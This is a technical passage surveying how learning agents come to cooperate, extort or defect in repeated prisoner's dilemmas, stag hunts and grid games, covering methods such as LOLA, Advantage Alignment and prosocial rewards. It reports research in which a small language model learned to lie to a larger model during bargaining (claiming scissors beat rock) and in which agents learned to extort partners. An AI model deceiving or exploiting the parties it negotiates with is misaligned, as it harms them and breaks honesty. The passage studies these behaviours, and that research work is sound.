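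Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites ran into this problem in 1996, when they trained Q-learners in the repeated dilemma. Their learners played well against a fixed Tit for Tat program but had trouble playing each other, and those with longer memories and longer periods of exploration did best. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster, Chen and colleagues tested gradient learners that remember the last round, in 50 training runs from random starting policies. Adding 2 to each payoff leaves the incentives unchanged and gives T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. On this scale the independent learners averaged 0.02 a round, with a standard deviation of 0.14. One cooperative run in fifty would produce both figures, so memory may have let an occasional pair cooperate.

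Defection also appears in games where cooperating takes many steps. Leibo and colleagues introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for a Markov game with identifiable cooperative and defecting policies whose payoffs against each other meet four conditions: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). Games resembling either the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt can qualify. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game from the first section, agents trained for 40 million steps. When training changed how often they fired at each other, they almost always fired more. These agents had no memory of earlier attacks, so they could not have learned to retaliate for them.

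### How LOLA changes the gradient

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule, known as LOLA after the title of their paper, that drops the assumption that the partner's policy is fixed. A LOLA agent tries to maximise the reward it will get after its partner has taken one learning step:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' policies, V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards, and η is the size of the step that the agent expects its partner to take. Earlier methods had predicted this step and prepared a good reply to it. LOLA also takes into account that the agent's own policy affects the step. For small steps, the agent moves its policy in the direction

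∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient of an independent learner. The second is the agent's gain from a change in its partner's policy, multiplied by the agent's influence on the partner's incentive to make that change.

The example above shows why this favours reciprocity. Let the LOLA agent be the player with probabilities a and b, and let a, b and p all start at 1/2.

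| Probability the agent could raise | Ordinary gradient | Agent's gain from partner's cooperation | Effect on partner's incentive to cooperate | Total gradient if η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (cooperate after cooperation) | −0.75 | 3.5 | +3 | +0.30 |
| b (cooperate after defection) | −0.75 | 3.5 | −4 | −2.15 |

An independent learner lowers both a, its probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, and b, its probability of cooperating after its partner defects. The LOLA agent raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards Tit for Tat, because rewarding cooperation and punishing defection both make the partner learn to cooperate, and this benefits the agent. If η is below about 0.07, the extra term that accounts for the partner's learning is too small, and the LOLA agent lowers a as well.

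This effect requires memory in the running dilemma. Without memory, an agent that defects more slightly weakens its partner's incentive to defect, because greed is larger than fear. The extra term then pushes the agent further towards defection. In the running stag hunt, the extra term helps even without memory, because each player's incentive to hunt stag grows when the other hunts stag more often. With η = 0.1, two LOLA agents that start with the same probability of hunting stag both learn to hunt stag if that probability is above about 0.44, whereas independent learners need to start above 2/3.

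In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA agents averaged 0.94 a round in the repeated dilemma, close to the 1 from mutual cooperation, and played Tit for Tat with a probability of 81%. When they had to estimate their gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, they averaged 0.83. A further experiment paired the two kinds of learner:

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
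|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LOLA and an independent learner | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Two LOLA agents | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A player does better with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever of the two its partner uses, so a self-interested designer choosing between them would choose LOLA. An independent learner also does much better against LOLA than against another independent learner, though it earns less than its LOLA partner.

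LOLA was less successful in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. Independent learners collected coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time if they had access to their partner's policy parameters, but only about 60% if they had to infer the policy from its moves. Since collecting coins regardless of colour gives about 50%, most of the cooperation depended on access that rival agents would rarely have.

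### When both agents use LOLA

LOLA assumes that the partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, call the method inconsistent for this reason. Each agent expects to shape its partner's learning but does not account for the partner doing the same. Each agent could assume that its partner uses LOLA, then that the partner assumes the same of it, and so on, but in some simple games these calculations never converge. COLA instead trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates in which each agent correctly predicts the other's step.

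Researchers had suspected that the inconsistency was also why LOLA can move agents away from stable points, which ordinary learning would settle at and return to after a small disturbance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can also move away from these points. Their agents earned close to the highest possible total in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but did not learn Tit for Tat, so LOLA's false assumption may help it learn to reciprocate. Stable opponent shaping, a separate repair, mixes LOLA with a rule that has stronger convergence guarantees, as *LOQA* (2024) explains, but it still assumes that the other agent is an independent learner.

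### Building in reciprocity

Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich took a different approach in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agent does not have to discover reciprocity, because its designers build it in:

1. Before meeting a partner, the agent learns two policies by playing against itself. It learns a cooperative policy by maximising the sum of both players' rewards and a defecting policy by maximising only its own.
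2. It starts a game with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much more the partner gained than it would have by cooperating, and adds this to a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the defecting policy for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

In the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, the partner gains 2 by defecting while the agent cooperates and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, both compared with mutual cooperation. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent defects for two rounds. The paper proves that if mutual cooperation is sufficiently better than mutual defection, even a partner that knows exactly how the agent works does best by cooperating whenever the agent does.

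Unlike LOLA, this agent can keep a partner cooperating within a single game, and the partner does not have to be a gradient learner. Foerster and colleagues object that hand-written rules like these limit how generally a method applies. That objection matters more for explaining how reciprocity can arise from self-interest than for building an agent that cooperates. The designer still has to decide in advance what counts as cooperation, which is difficult when there are several ways to divide the gains.

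The same rule would fail in the report's running stag hunt example. A partner that hunts hare while the agent hunts stag gets 3 instead of the 4 it would get by hunting stag too, so the agent would calculate that the partner had gained nothing and would not punish it. The agent would keep hunting stag alone for 0 a round, although hunting hare would earn it 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed the agent only for games in which mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, which excludes the stag hunt.

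### From extortion to cooperation

LOLA looks only about one learning step ahead. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that observe a partner over a long series of games. A partner that learns independently updates its policy after every batch of games, while the learning-aware agent updates only at the end of the series. This lets the learning-aware agent discover by trial and error how its moves affect what its partner learns, without access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

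The paper uses such agents to explain, in three steps, how self-interest can produce cooperation. First, a learning-aware agent learns to extort independent learners, much as Press and Dyson's fixed strategy did. It learns this even if it starts out always defecting.

Second, two extortioners push each other towards cooperation. Cooperation is the best reply to an extortioner, so each has an incentive to cooperate more. As both respond to this incentive, their strategies become less extortionate.

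Third, in a population of both independent learners and learning-aware agents, permanent defection is unprofitable because a learning-aware agent that always defects misses the chance to extort the independent learners. The other learning-aware agents make extortion less profitable than cooperation. In simulations with exact gradients and 32 random starting points, mixed groups came to cooperate, whereas groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. No agent in the latter groups updated its policy during a series of games, so none could observe how its behaviour changed what another agent learned.

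This argument also explains why LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from its partner's current policy. After one or two simulated steps, the simulated learner still plays much like the real partner, so the agent is in effect learning against both an independent learner and another extortioner. After many steps, the simulated learner no longer resembles the real partner, and only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead. The second group did badly because both agents were trying to extort each other, not because they had become permanent defectors. A policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead still extorted a new independent learner.

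A learning-aware agent could lead a partner to cooperate in the stag hunt without any threat. Suppose an independent learner starts out always hunting hare and has a step size of 0.1. If the agent hunts stag every time, the learner's gradient toward stag is +1, and it hunts stag with certainty after ten steps. With one round per step, the agent earns 18 over those ten steps, compared with 20 if both had kept hunting hare. It then earns 4 a round instead of 2, so it recovers the loss in the next round. An independent learner would never accept this early loss, because its gradient toward stag against a hare hunter is −2. In the prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperation would only teach the learner to defect.

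Meulemans and colleagues also tested their agents in CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players collect apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Each player does better if the other does the cleaning, and either can attack the other to freeze it temporarily. Learning-aware agents got independent learners to attack less and do more of the cleaning, but those learners still earned more than they did against agents trained with other methods. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less. This shows that the effect can also occur in a game where cooperation takes many coordinated actions, though CleanUp-lite is still a small game.

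### Adapting within a single match

The explanation so far requires two types of agent, one learning faster than the other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that one type is enough if it can adapt during a match. Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that read the whole history of a match before each move. Such a network can adapt to its partner without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Ordinary training changes the parameters slowly, over many matches.

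The researchers trained these agents in 100-round matches of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1 as above. Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed player with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the moves which kind of partner it had.

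Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for independent learners. In the other, a network learned to predict how matches continue, and the agent favoured moves that led to higher rewards in simulations of the next 15 rounds. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random starting points.

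The agents had to learn from the random players how to recognise a partner's strategy and respond to it. They do not seem to have learned to cooperate directly from these players, since in a long match against one, always cooperating earns more than always defecting in only about 7% of cases.

Two further experiments tested this explanation. When the researchers removed the random players, the learning agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the random players but told each agent at the start whom it was facing, along with the exact probabilities of any random player. The second experiment is more informative because it kept the same partners and removed only the need to identify them. For the prediction-based method, the first experiment also changed the data used before the main training, so removing the random players may not explain all of the difference.

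Weis and colleagues then reproduced the three steps separately:

- An agent trained only against random players learned to find a good reply to its partner during the match.
- The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it.
- Two of these extortioners, trained against each other, became more cooperative both within matches and over the course of training.

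The last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting point. The researchers also tuned the A2C settings for each experiment, so the results do not show how often cooperation would emerge without tuning.

The agents trained with A2C cooperate even though they are independent learners, which usually come to defect. The outcome can depend on which partners they train with and whether they have to adapt to those partners. Weis and colleagues suggest that cooperation might emerge in a similar way among language models, which also learn from context and train on text by many different people. This remains a hypothesis because their experiment used small networks in a single game.

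### Training language models to reciprocate

Other experiments with language models give some reason for doubt. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with ordinary reinforcement learning, each model playing against itself to maximise its own reward. The repeated dilemma used the running example's payoffs but called the moves A and B. All the models started with average rewards above those of mutual defection, but they drifted towards defection as training went on, losing whatever cooperative habits they had picked up from human text.

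The models also became greedy in two bargaining games. In Split No-Comm, the players see how much each of them values three kinds of item and then claim as many of each as they like. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine who values the coins more, so the players have to exchange messages to find out. If their claims add up to more than is available, each receives a share in proportion to its claim. Trained agents honestly told each other their hands but still claimed all the coins.

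As a remedy, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a descendant of LOLA. LOLA itself is impractical for language models because its computing cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment changes only how much credit each move receives during training. An "advantage" is the amount by which a move turned out better than expected for a player. Ordinary training credits a move with the agent's own advantage, and the new method adds a second term:

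credit = own advantage + β × (partner's advantage) × (discounted sum of own past advantages),

where β sets the strength of the second term and includes a discount factor. If the agent has done well recently, the sum is positive and training reinforces moves that help the partner. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and training reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The rule therefore builds a form of reciprocity into training, although the agent still has to learn which actions help or hurt.

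In the repeated dilemma, Qwen agents trained this way earned an average reward of about 2.96 per round when they played each other, compared with 1.0 when the researchers removed the second term. They cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, and against one that always defected, they lost reward mainly in the first round. The table shows average rewards per round in the bargaining games, listed in the same order as the players' names. The greedy and cooperative players followed fixed rules in Split No-Comm, but in Trust-and-Split they were models trained to maximise their own reward and the sum of both rewards, respectively.

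| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and a cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and a greedy player | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

Advantage Alignment agents lost very little to greedy players, whereas cooperators lost heavily to them. But the Advantage Alignment agents also exploited cooperators in both bargaining games, just as the trained programs in the tournaments exploited opponents that never retaliated.

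Prompting the untrained model to play Tit for Tat produced behaviour similar to the trained model's in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so training may be unnecessary there. The prompt did not produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games, where an agent must first judge whether a claim or a message counts as defection.

### The risk of exploitation

Agents trained with several of these methods learn to exploit others before they learn to cooperate, and they can continue to exploit afterwards. The learning-aware agents of Meulemans and colleagues learned to cooperate with each other but still extorted independent learners. Over a series of games, they first encouraged the learner to cooperate, then defected more towards the end. In experiments by Weis and colleagues, an A2C agent earned about 1.25 a round against a frozen partner, which leaves the partner at most 0.5, half the payoff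 for mutual cooperation. Tests in which agents play only against copies of themselves would miss this behaviour.

Being extorted can still be better than mutual defection, as it was for the independent learners paired with LOLA. A partner that doesn't learn has no such protection. Piche and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model with fixed parameters and low reasoning effort. In Trust-and-Split, the small model's reward rose while the larger model's fell. The small model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which made it appear to value the coins more, and the larger model accepted the claim. A single training run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. The larger models could not adjust to the trick between matches, which put them at a disadvantage, so these results are little evidence of how they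 would fare if they could adjust.

A model trained instead against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent could not gain an advantage over it and learned to cooperate. This result is the best evidence that the method can protect an agent as well as make it cooperative, though it covers only one kind of attack.

Ordinary self-interested training led to greedy behaviour in all three families of language models and all three games, as the small dilemmas had predicted. The dilemmas predicted the remedy less well. About two of eight training runs with Advantage Alignment failed, ending in greedy play. In a test on Olmo 3, a model from outside the Qwen family, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. Every game had only two players.

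The method also needs the other agent's advantages during training. A laboratory that trains both agents can easily supply these, but competing companies would have to share information about their agents' rewards or estimate it from behaviour. In the Coin Game, LOLA lost much of its effect when it had to infer its partner's policy from behaviour.

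## Agents that value their partner's reward

The learning rules in the last section mostly changed how an agent pursues its own reward. Designers can also change what the agent pursues. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent as one that maximises

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward,

where α, the agent's prosociality, lies between 0 and 1. An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally, and one with α = 1 cares only about its partner's. The payoff table stays the same, and so do the rewards that the agents collect.

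### What prosociality does to each game

When both players make the same move they receive the same reward, so the weights make no difference. They matter when one player cooperates and the other defects. The cooperator then values the outcome at S + α(T − S) instead of S, and the defector values it at T − α(T − S) instead of T. Cooperation therefore gains α(T − S) over defection against any partner, and the gradient from the first section becomes

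rate = q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P) + α(T − S).

Greed and fear both shrink by the same amount, which is 3α in the running stag hunt and 5α in the running dilemma.

| Prosociality (α) | Rate in the stag hunt | Hunts stag if q is above | Rate in the dilemma | Move in the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3q − 2 | 2/3 | −1 − q | Always defects |
| 0.1 | 3q − 1.7 | 0.57 | −0.5 − q | Always defects |
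| 0.3 | 3q − 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.5 − q | Cooperates if q is below 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 3q − 0.5 | 1/6 | 1.5 − q | Always cooperates |
| 0.7 | 3q + 0.1 | No threshold | 2.5 − q | Always cooperates |

In the stag hunt the critical belief is now p* = (2 − 3α)/3. It reaches zero at α = 2/3, and at or above that value hunting stag is the agent's best move whatever its partner does. Prosociality this strong can reduce the pair's total reward. An agent that hunts stag beside a permanent hare hunter lowers its own reward from 2 to 0 and raises its partner's only from 2 to 3, so the total falls from 4 to 3. An agent with α of at most 0.5 never does this, because it gives up reward only if its partner gains more than the agent loses. Peysakhovich and Lerer used α = 0.5 for the prosocial agents in their experiments for this reason.

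In the prisoner's dilemma, defection still dominates when prosociality α is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the agents face a game of chicken, in which each player's best move is the opposite of the other's. If two learners both have α = 0.3 and one starts out slightly more likely to cooperate, that one learns to cooperate with certainty and earns 0, while the other learns to defect and earns 5. Above 0.4, cooperation dominates, so two such agents cooperate and earn 3 each.

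A selfish partner defects whatever the agent's α. The agent's rate against a defector is 5α − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.2, so even an agent with α just above 0.2 learns to cooperate with this partner. The partner then gets a reward of 5 and the agent gets 0.

### Why one prosocial agent can be enough in a stag hunt

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's prosociality enlarges the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium. The critical belief for any stag hunt is

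p* = ((P − S) − α(T − S)) / ((R − T) + (P − S)),

which falls as α rises. It reaches zero at α = (P − S)/(T − S). If just one of the two agents is at least that prosocial, joint stag hunting is the only stable result of learning, apart from borderline cases. The result extends to symmetric games with more than two moves if every pair of moves forms a stag hunt.

The proof relies on both players ranking the two equilibria in the same order. Joint stag hunting gives each player the highest reward, so prosociality can never remove it as an equilibrium, though it can remove joint hare hunting. An agent that tends to hunt stag also gives its partner a selfish reason to do the same.

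In the first section, two selfish learners that both started with a 0.6 probability of hunting stag ended up hunting hare. If one of them has α = 0.5, its probability of hunting stag rises at once. The selfish learner's probability falls to 0.58, then rises once its partner hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time. Both hunt stag with certainty after seven steps. When starting points are drawn at random, as in the earlier table of basins, 22% lead to stag for two selfish learners, 65% if one has α = 0.5 and 94% if both do.

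Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the theorem with policy-gradient learners in a stag hunt with R = 2 and T = P = 1, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did badly when that payoff was low. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but it did not guarantee success. This follows from the formula, because when T equals P, prosociality of 0.5 halves p*, so the threshold drops below one half but never to zero.

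### Groups, and the limits of one agent's influence

The same study placed five learning agents on a network. Each agent chose one move per round and played it against all its neighbours. On a star network, where four agents were connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted stag. When all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little effect.

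With the running payoffs, an outer agent on the star hunts stag once the centre does so more than two-thirds of the time. In the fully connected group, an agent that always hunts stag makes up only a quarter of the neighbours of each of the others. The others hunt stag only if their remaining neighbours do so with a probability above about 56%, compared with 67% if no agent were certain to hunt stag.

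The weak-link game, the minimum-effort game described earlier, was harder still. Peysakhovich and Lerer had five learners choose efforts from 0 to 5 and made the prosocial ones value the group's average reward as well as their own. The learners still coordinated poorly on the highest effort, even when all five were prosocial and the return on effort was high.

Concern for others gives a player little reason to work harder in this game, because its effort helps nobody if someone else is doing less. In the earlier example with efforts of 0 or 5, a selfish player had to be 84% sure that each of the other four would choose 5. That threshold falls to 74% for a player that puts half its weight on the group's average reward, and to 56% for one that cares only about the average. In the two-player stag hunt, by contrast, prosociality of 0.5 cut the threshold from 67% to 17%.

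### Why Harvest was easier than the Markov stag hunt

Prosociality also helped in the grid games from the second section, and in Escalation Pong, which the agents learned from raw screen images. In this version of the Atari game, both players get a reward of 1 for every hit. When one player misses, the other receives a penalty proportional to the length of the rally, as in Coordinated Escalation.

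Outcomes in the two escalation games changed as smoothly with prosociality as with the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, prosociality of 0.5 halves the confidence an agent needs in its partner to stay, from 50% to 25% after one step and from 90% to 45% after nine, because the agent counts half of the penalty its partner would receive if it left.

One prosocial agent was enough to help in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov stag hunt. In Harvest, an agent with α = 0.5 values a young plant at 0.5 instead of 1, because its partner gets nothing from a young plant, but still values a mature plant at 2. Agents often find mature plants while exploring at random, so the prosocial agent can easily learn to wait. More plants then mature, and the selfish partner learns from those.

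In the Markov stag hunt, prosociality reduces the penalty for meeting the stag alone but does not remove it. Agents often meet the stag alone early in training, so a prosocial agent also learns to avoid it. If both agents are prosocial, each has another reason to step onto the stag, because doing so spares its partner the penalty. A selfish partner soon avoids the stag, so a single prosocial agent has nobody to hunt with. The theorem covers payoffs and starting beliefs, but neither helps much if the agents rarely experience a successful hunt.

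### Aversion to unequal rewards

A prosocial agent cares how much its partner gets. An inequity-averse agent cares about the difference between their rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, which for two players is

utility = own reward − envy × (amount behind partner) − guilt × (amount ahead of partner).

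Envy and guilt are names for the two weights. In the running dilemma, a guilt weight of 0.5 lowers the value of exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Defection is still better against a defector, because guilt applies only when the agent earns more than its partner. The dilemma therefore becomes a stag hunt with p* = 2/3. An agent with this guilt weight learns to defect against a selfish partner, whereas an agent with α = 0.5 cooperates and gets nothing.

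In the running stag hunt example, the same guilt weight lowers p* from 0.67 to 0.44, while an envy weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.78. No amount of guilt brings p* to zero, because a lone stag hunter always earns less than its partner and guilt therefore doesn't change its payoff.

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two Markov games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, which earns the cleaner no reward. In Harvest, which differs from the game of that name above, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, and not at all once an area is bare. In both games, an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

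| Type of agent | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Little cleaning | Apples run out |
| Guilt only | Two of five clean steadily, high total reward | Small improvement |
| Envy only | No improvement | Large improvement, even with one envious agent |

Guilt worked in Cleanup because cleaning, which produces apples for others, is the quickest way for an agent to stop being ahead. Envy worked in Harvest because envious agents fined those who took more, and those agents learned to hold back, though the group lost much of its reward to fines. Both benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, which suggests that the signal helps because it links a selfish act to its harm long before the apples run out.

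Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as quite exploitable, since agents cooperated in Cleanup only when most or all of the group were guilty. Guilt protects an agent in a two-move game, but in Cleanup an agent can be ahead of some partners and behind others, and the apples it makes possible go to whoever is in the field.

### Giving reward away

Prosociality and inequity aversion both require a designer to change the reward an agent maximizes. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) left the agents selfish but added moves that let them give some of their own reward to the other player. They proved that in a one-shot game, a player always does better by making the same move without the gift. Players therefore give nothing at equilibrium, and the original game's equilibria don't change, so mutual defection is still the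 only equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learners reach in a stag hunt. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of value-based learners 1,024 times in each condition, with R = 2, T = P = 1 and gifts of 10.

| Payoff for hunting alone | p* | Reached stag without gifts | Reached stag with gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.75 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 0.88 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
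| −10 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

In a one-shot game, the giver cannot make a gift depend on the other player's move, so the gift adds the same expected amount to hunting stag and to hunting hare and leaves p* unchanged. It is therefore doubtful that the gains came from gifts reducing the partner's risk, as Wang and colleagues suggest. At every level of risk, about a fifth of the pairs with gifts reached stag, so gifts this large may have made learning less sensitive to the other payoffs. That would also explain the slight loss at the lowest risk. In a ten-round version, where each agent saw its partner's last move and a gift could reward earlier behaviour, success rose from 0% to 19.7% with gifts.

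Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, object that self-interested agents may have no reason to start caring about others' rewards. They propose binding contracts under which each player gives away a fixed share of its reward. If two players each give the other a share α, each player's final reward has the same formula as the prosocial utility, so cooperation becomes dominant in the running example of the prisoner's dilemma when α exceeds 40%. Under the contract, however, a player that cooperates while its partner defects actually receives part of the partner's reward.

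Even a one-sided commitment can benefit the agent that makes it. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, if a selfish agent commits to giving its partner 30% of its reward and then defects, the partner gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting. The partner therefore cooperates, and the agent keeps 3.5. Prosociality could not make the partner cooperate, because it changes only the agent's own incentives.

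### How much concern larger games require

In Markov games, researchers have to find the threshold by experiment. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven agents to be selfish, then gradually raised the share of reward they exchanged. In Commons Harvest, which resembles the Harvest game of Hughes and colleagues, the group's total reward rose from 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward to 540 when it kept 29%. An agent that keeps 29% still weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any one partner's. In Clean Up, the estimated threshold was between 25% and 29%.

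Sharing everything equally, which leaves each agent 14% of its own reward, was not the best policy in either game. When the researchers trained agents without the selfish starting phase, the threshold share did better than equal sharing. They suggest that an agent can more easily learn which of its actions matter if its own reward counts for more than the others' rewards. Agents in these runs also learned to cooperate while keeping slightly more than the threshold share, so the threshold measures how much agents must share to unlearn selfish habits.

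After training with exchange in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full time and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards. Under prosociality alone, it would have received nothing.

That outcome occurred in practice in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), which trained groups of five agents in Clean Up. The most productive group, whose agents valued the others' average reward, collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group of inequity-averse agents collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

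Combining the two preferences may avoid some of this trade-off. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a difficult version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time. Agents that weighed both rewards equally always split into one cleaner and one free rider. When agents instead put a weight of 0.7 on their partner's reward and also preferred equal rewards, both cleaned in nine of ten runs, and their total reward was about 70% higher. Because the weight changed too, the preference for equality may not explain all of the gain. In a separate test, extreme concern for the partner made the division of work and reward much less equal.

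All these preferences need information about the partner's reward, which a rival has little reason to reveal. Each of Mohamed and colleagues' agents estimates it by learning a model of its own reward from experience and applying that model to what it sees the others do. In Clean Up, this worked about as well as knowing the true rewards. Inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards, but the agents using estimates also had a forecast of future rewards, which probably explains the difference. Without the forecast, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks worse off than it is, because its apples have yet to grow.

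The method requires each agent to receive the others' observations and actions during training, and its estimates match the true rewards only if all agents value the same things. When the agents saw only part of the map, cooperation among the inequity-averse ones collapsed because the forecast became misleading.

In most of this work, the experimenter sets or tunes the weights, but agents can also learn how much to share. Willis and colleagues describe an algorithm by Ian Gemp and co-authors in which players adjust how much of each other's losses they bear as they train.

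### Whether prosociality serves the agent's own interest

Peysakhovich and Lerer claim that in a stag hunt, a designer who cares only about one agent's reward can still benefit from making that agent prosocial. Treating the choice of α as a move lets us check this claim in both running games. The table shows an agent's reward per round once learning has finished, when each designer chooses either α = 0 or α = 0.5. The stag hunt figures are averages over random starting points.

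| Agent's type | Stag hunt, selfish partner | Stag hunt, prosocial partner | Dilemma, selfish partner | Dilemma, prosocial partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1 | 5 |
| Prosocial | 3.3 | 3.9 | 0 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, a prosocial agent earns more than a selfish one with either kind of partner, so even a selfish designer should build a prosocial agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designers' choice has the same payoffs as the game itself. Both designers would gain if both built prosocial agents, but each does better by building a selfish one.

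The result for the stag hunt depends on the partner learning. Suppose the partner hunts stag 40% of the time and never changes. Hunting hare earns 2.4 a round and hunting stag earns 1.6, but an agent with α = 0.5 hunts stag because 40% is above its threshold of 1/6. Against a partner that always hunts hare, the same agent also learns to hunt hare, but more slowly than a selfish agent does. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that selfishness is better when the partner does not adapt enough. They add that when an agent has little influence on its partner's reward, including that reward in its goal mostly adds noise and can slow learning.

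They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and suggest conditional cooperation for such games. Their reciprocating agent, described in the last section, combines prosociality with conditional cooperation. It learns its cooperative policy from the sum of both agents' rewards, which is the same goal as α = 0.5.

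## When safety constraints produce cooperation

A designer can also leave an agent's goal unchanged and restrict which moves it may make. Researchers describe many such restrictions as safety constraints, but they can have opposite effects on cooperation. Three types matter in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma:

- A loss limit stops the agent from risking more than a set amount of its own reward.
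- A cooperation rule forbids defection outright, for example "never hunt hare".
- A conditional norm forbids defection only in some situations, for example "do not defect against a partner that cooperated in the last round".

Unlike a loss limit, which protects the agent itself, a cooperation rule or a conditional norm protects the agent's partner and can expose the agent to losses that a loss limit would forbid.

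### Why a loss limit can rule out cooperation

In both games, an agent that defects gets at least P whatever its partner does, while an agent that cooperates may get only S, which is lower. In the running examples, the worst case is 2 for hare and 0 for stag in the stag hunt, and 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating in the dilemma. If a safety rule forbids every move that could give the agent less than it can guarantee itself, the agent has to defect in both games.

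This rule does more harm in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent would defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma anyway, so the rule changes nothing there. In the stag hunt, it removes the better of the two equilibria, so both players get 2 instead of 4.

A looser limit allows some risk. Against a permanent defector, an agent that cooperates with probability p earns p(P − S) less per round on average than one that defects. If the limit on this loss is 1 per round, the agent can always cooperate in the dilemma but can hunt stag only half the time in the stag hunt. That is below the critical belief of 2/3, so a learning partner switches to hare, and the agent then has no reason to hunt stag either. Any limit under 4/3 per round has this effect in the stag hunt.

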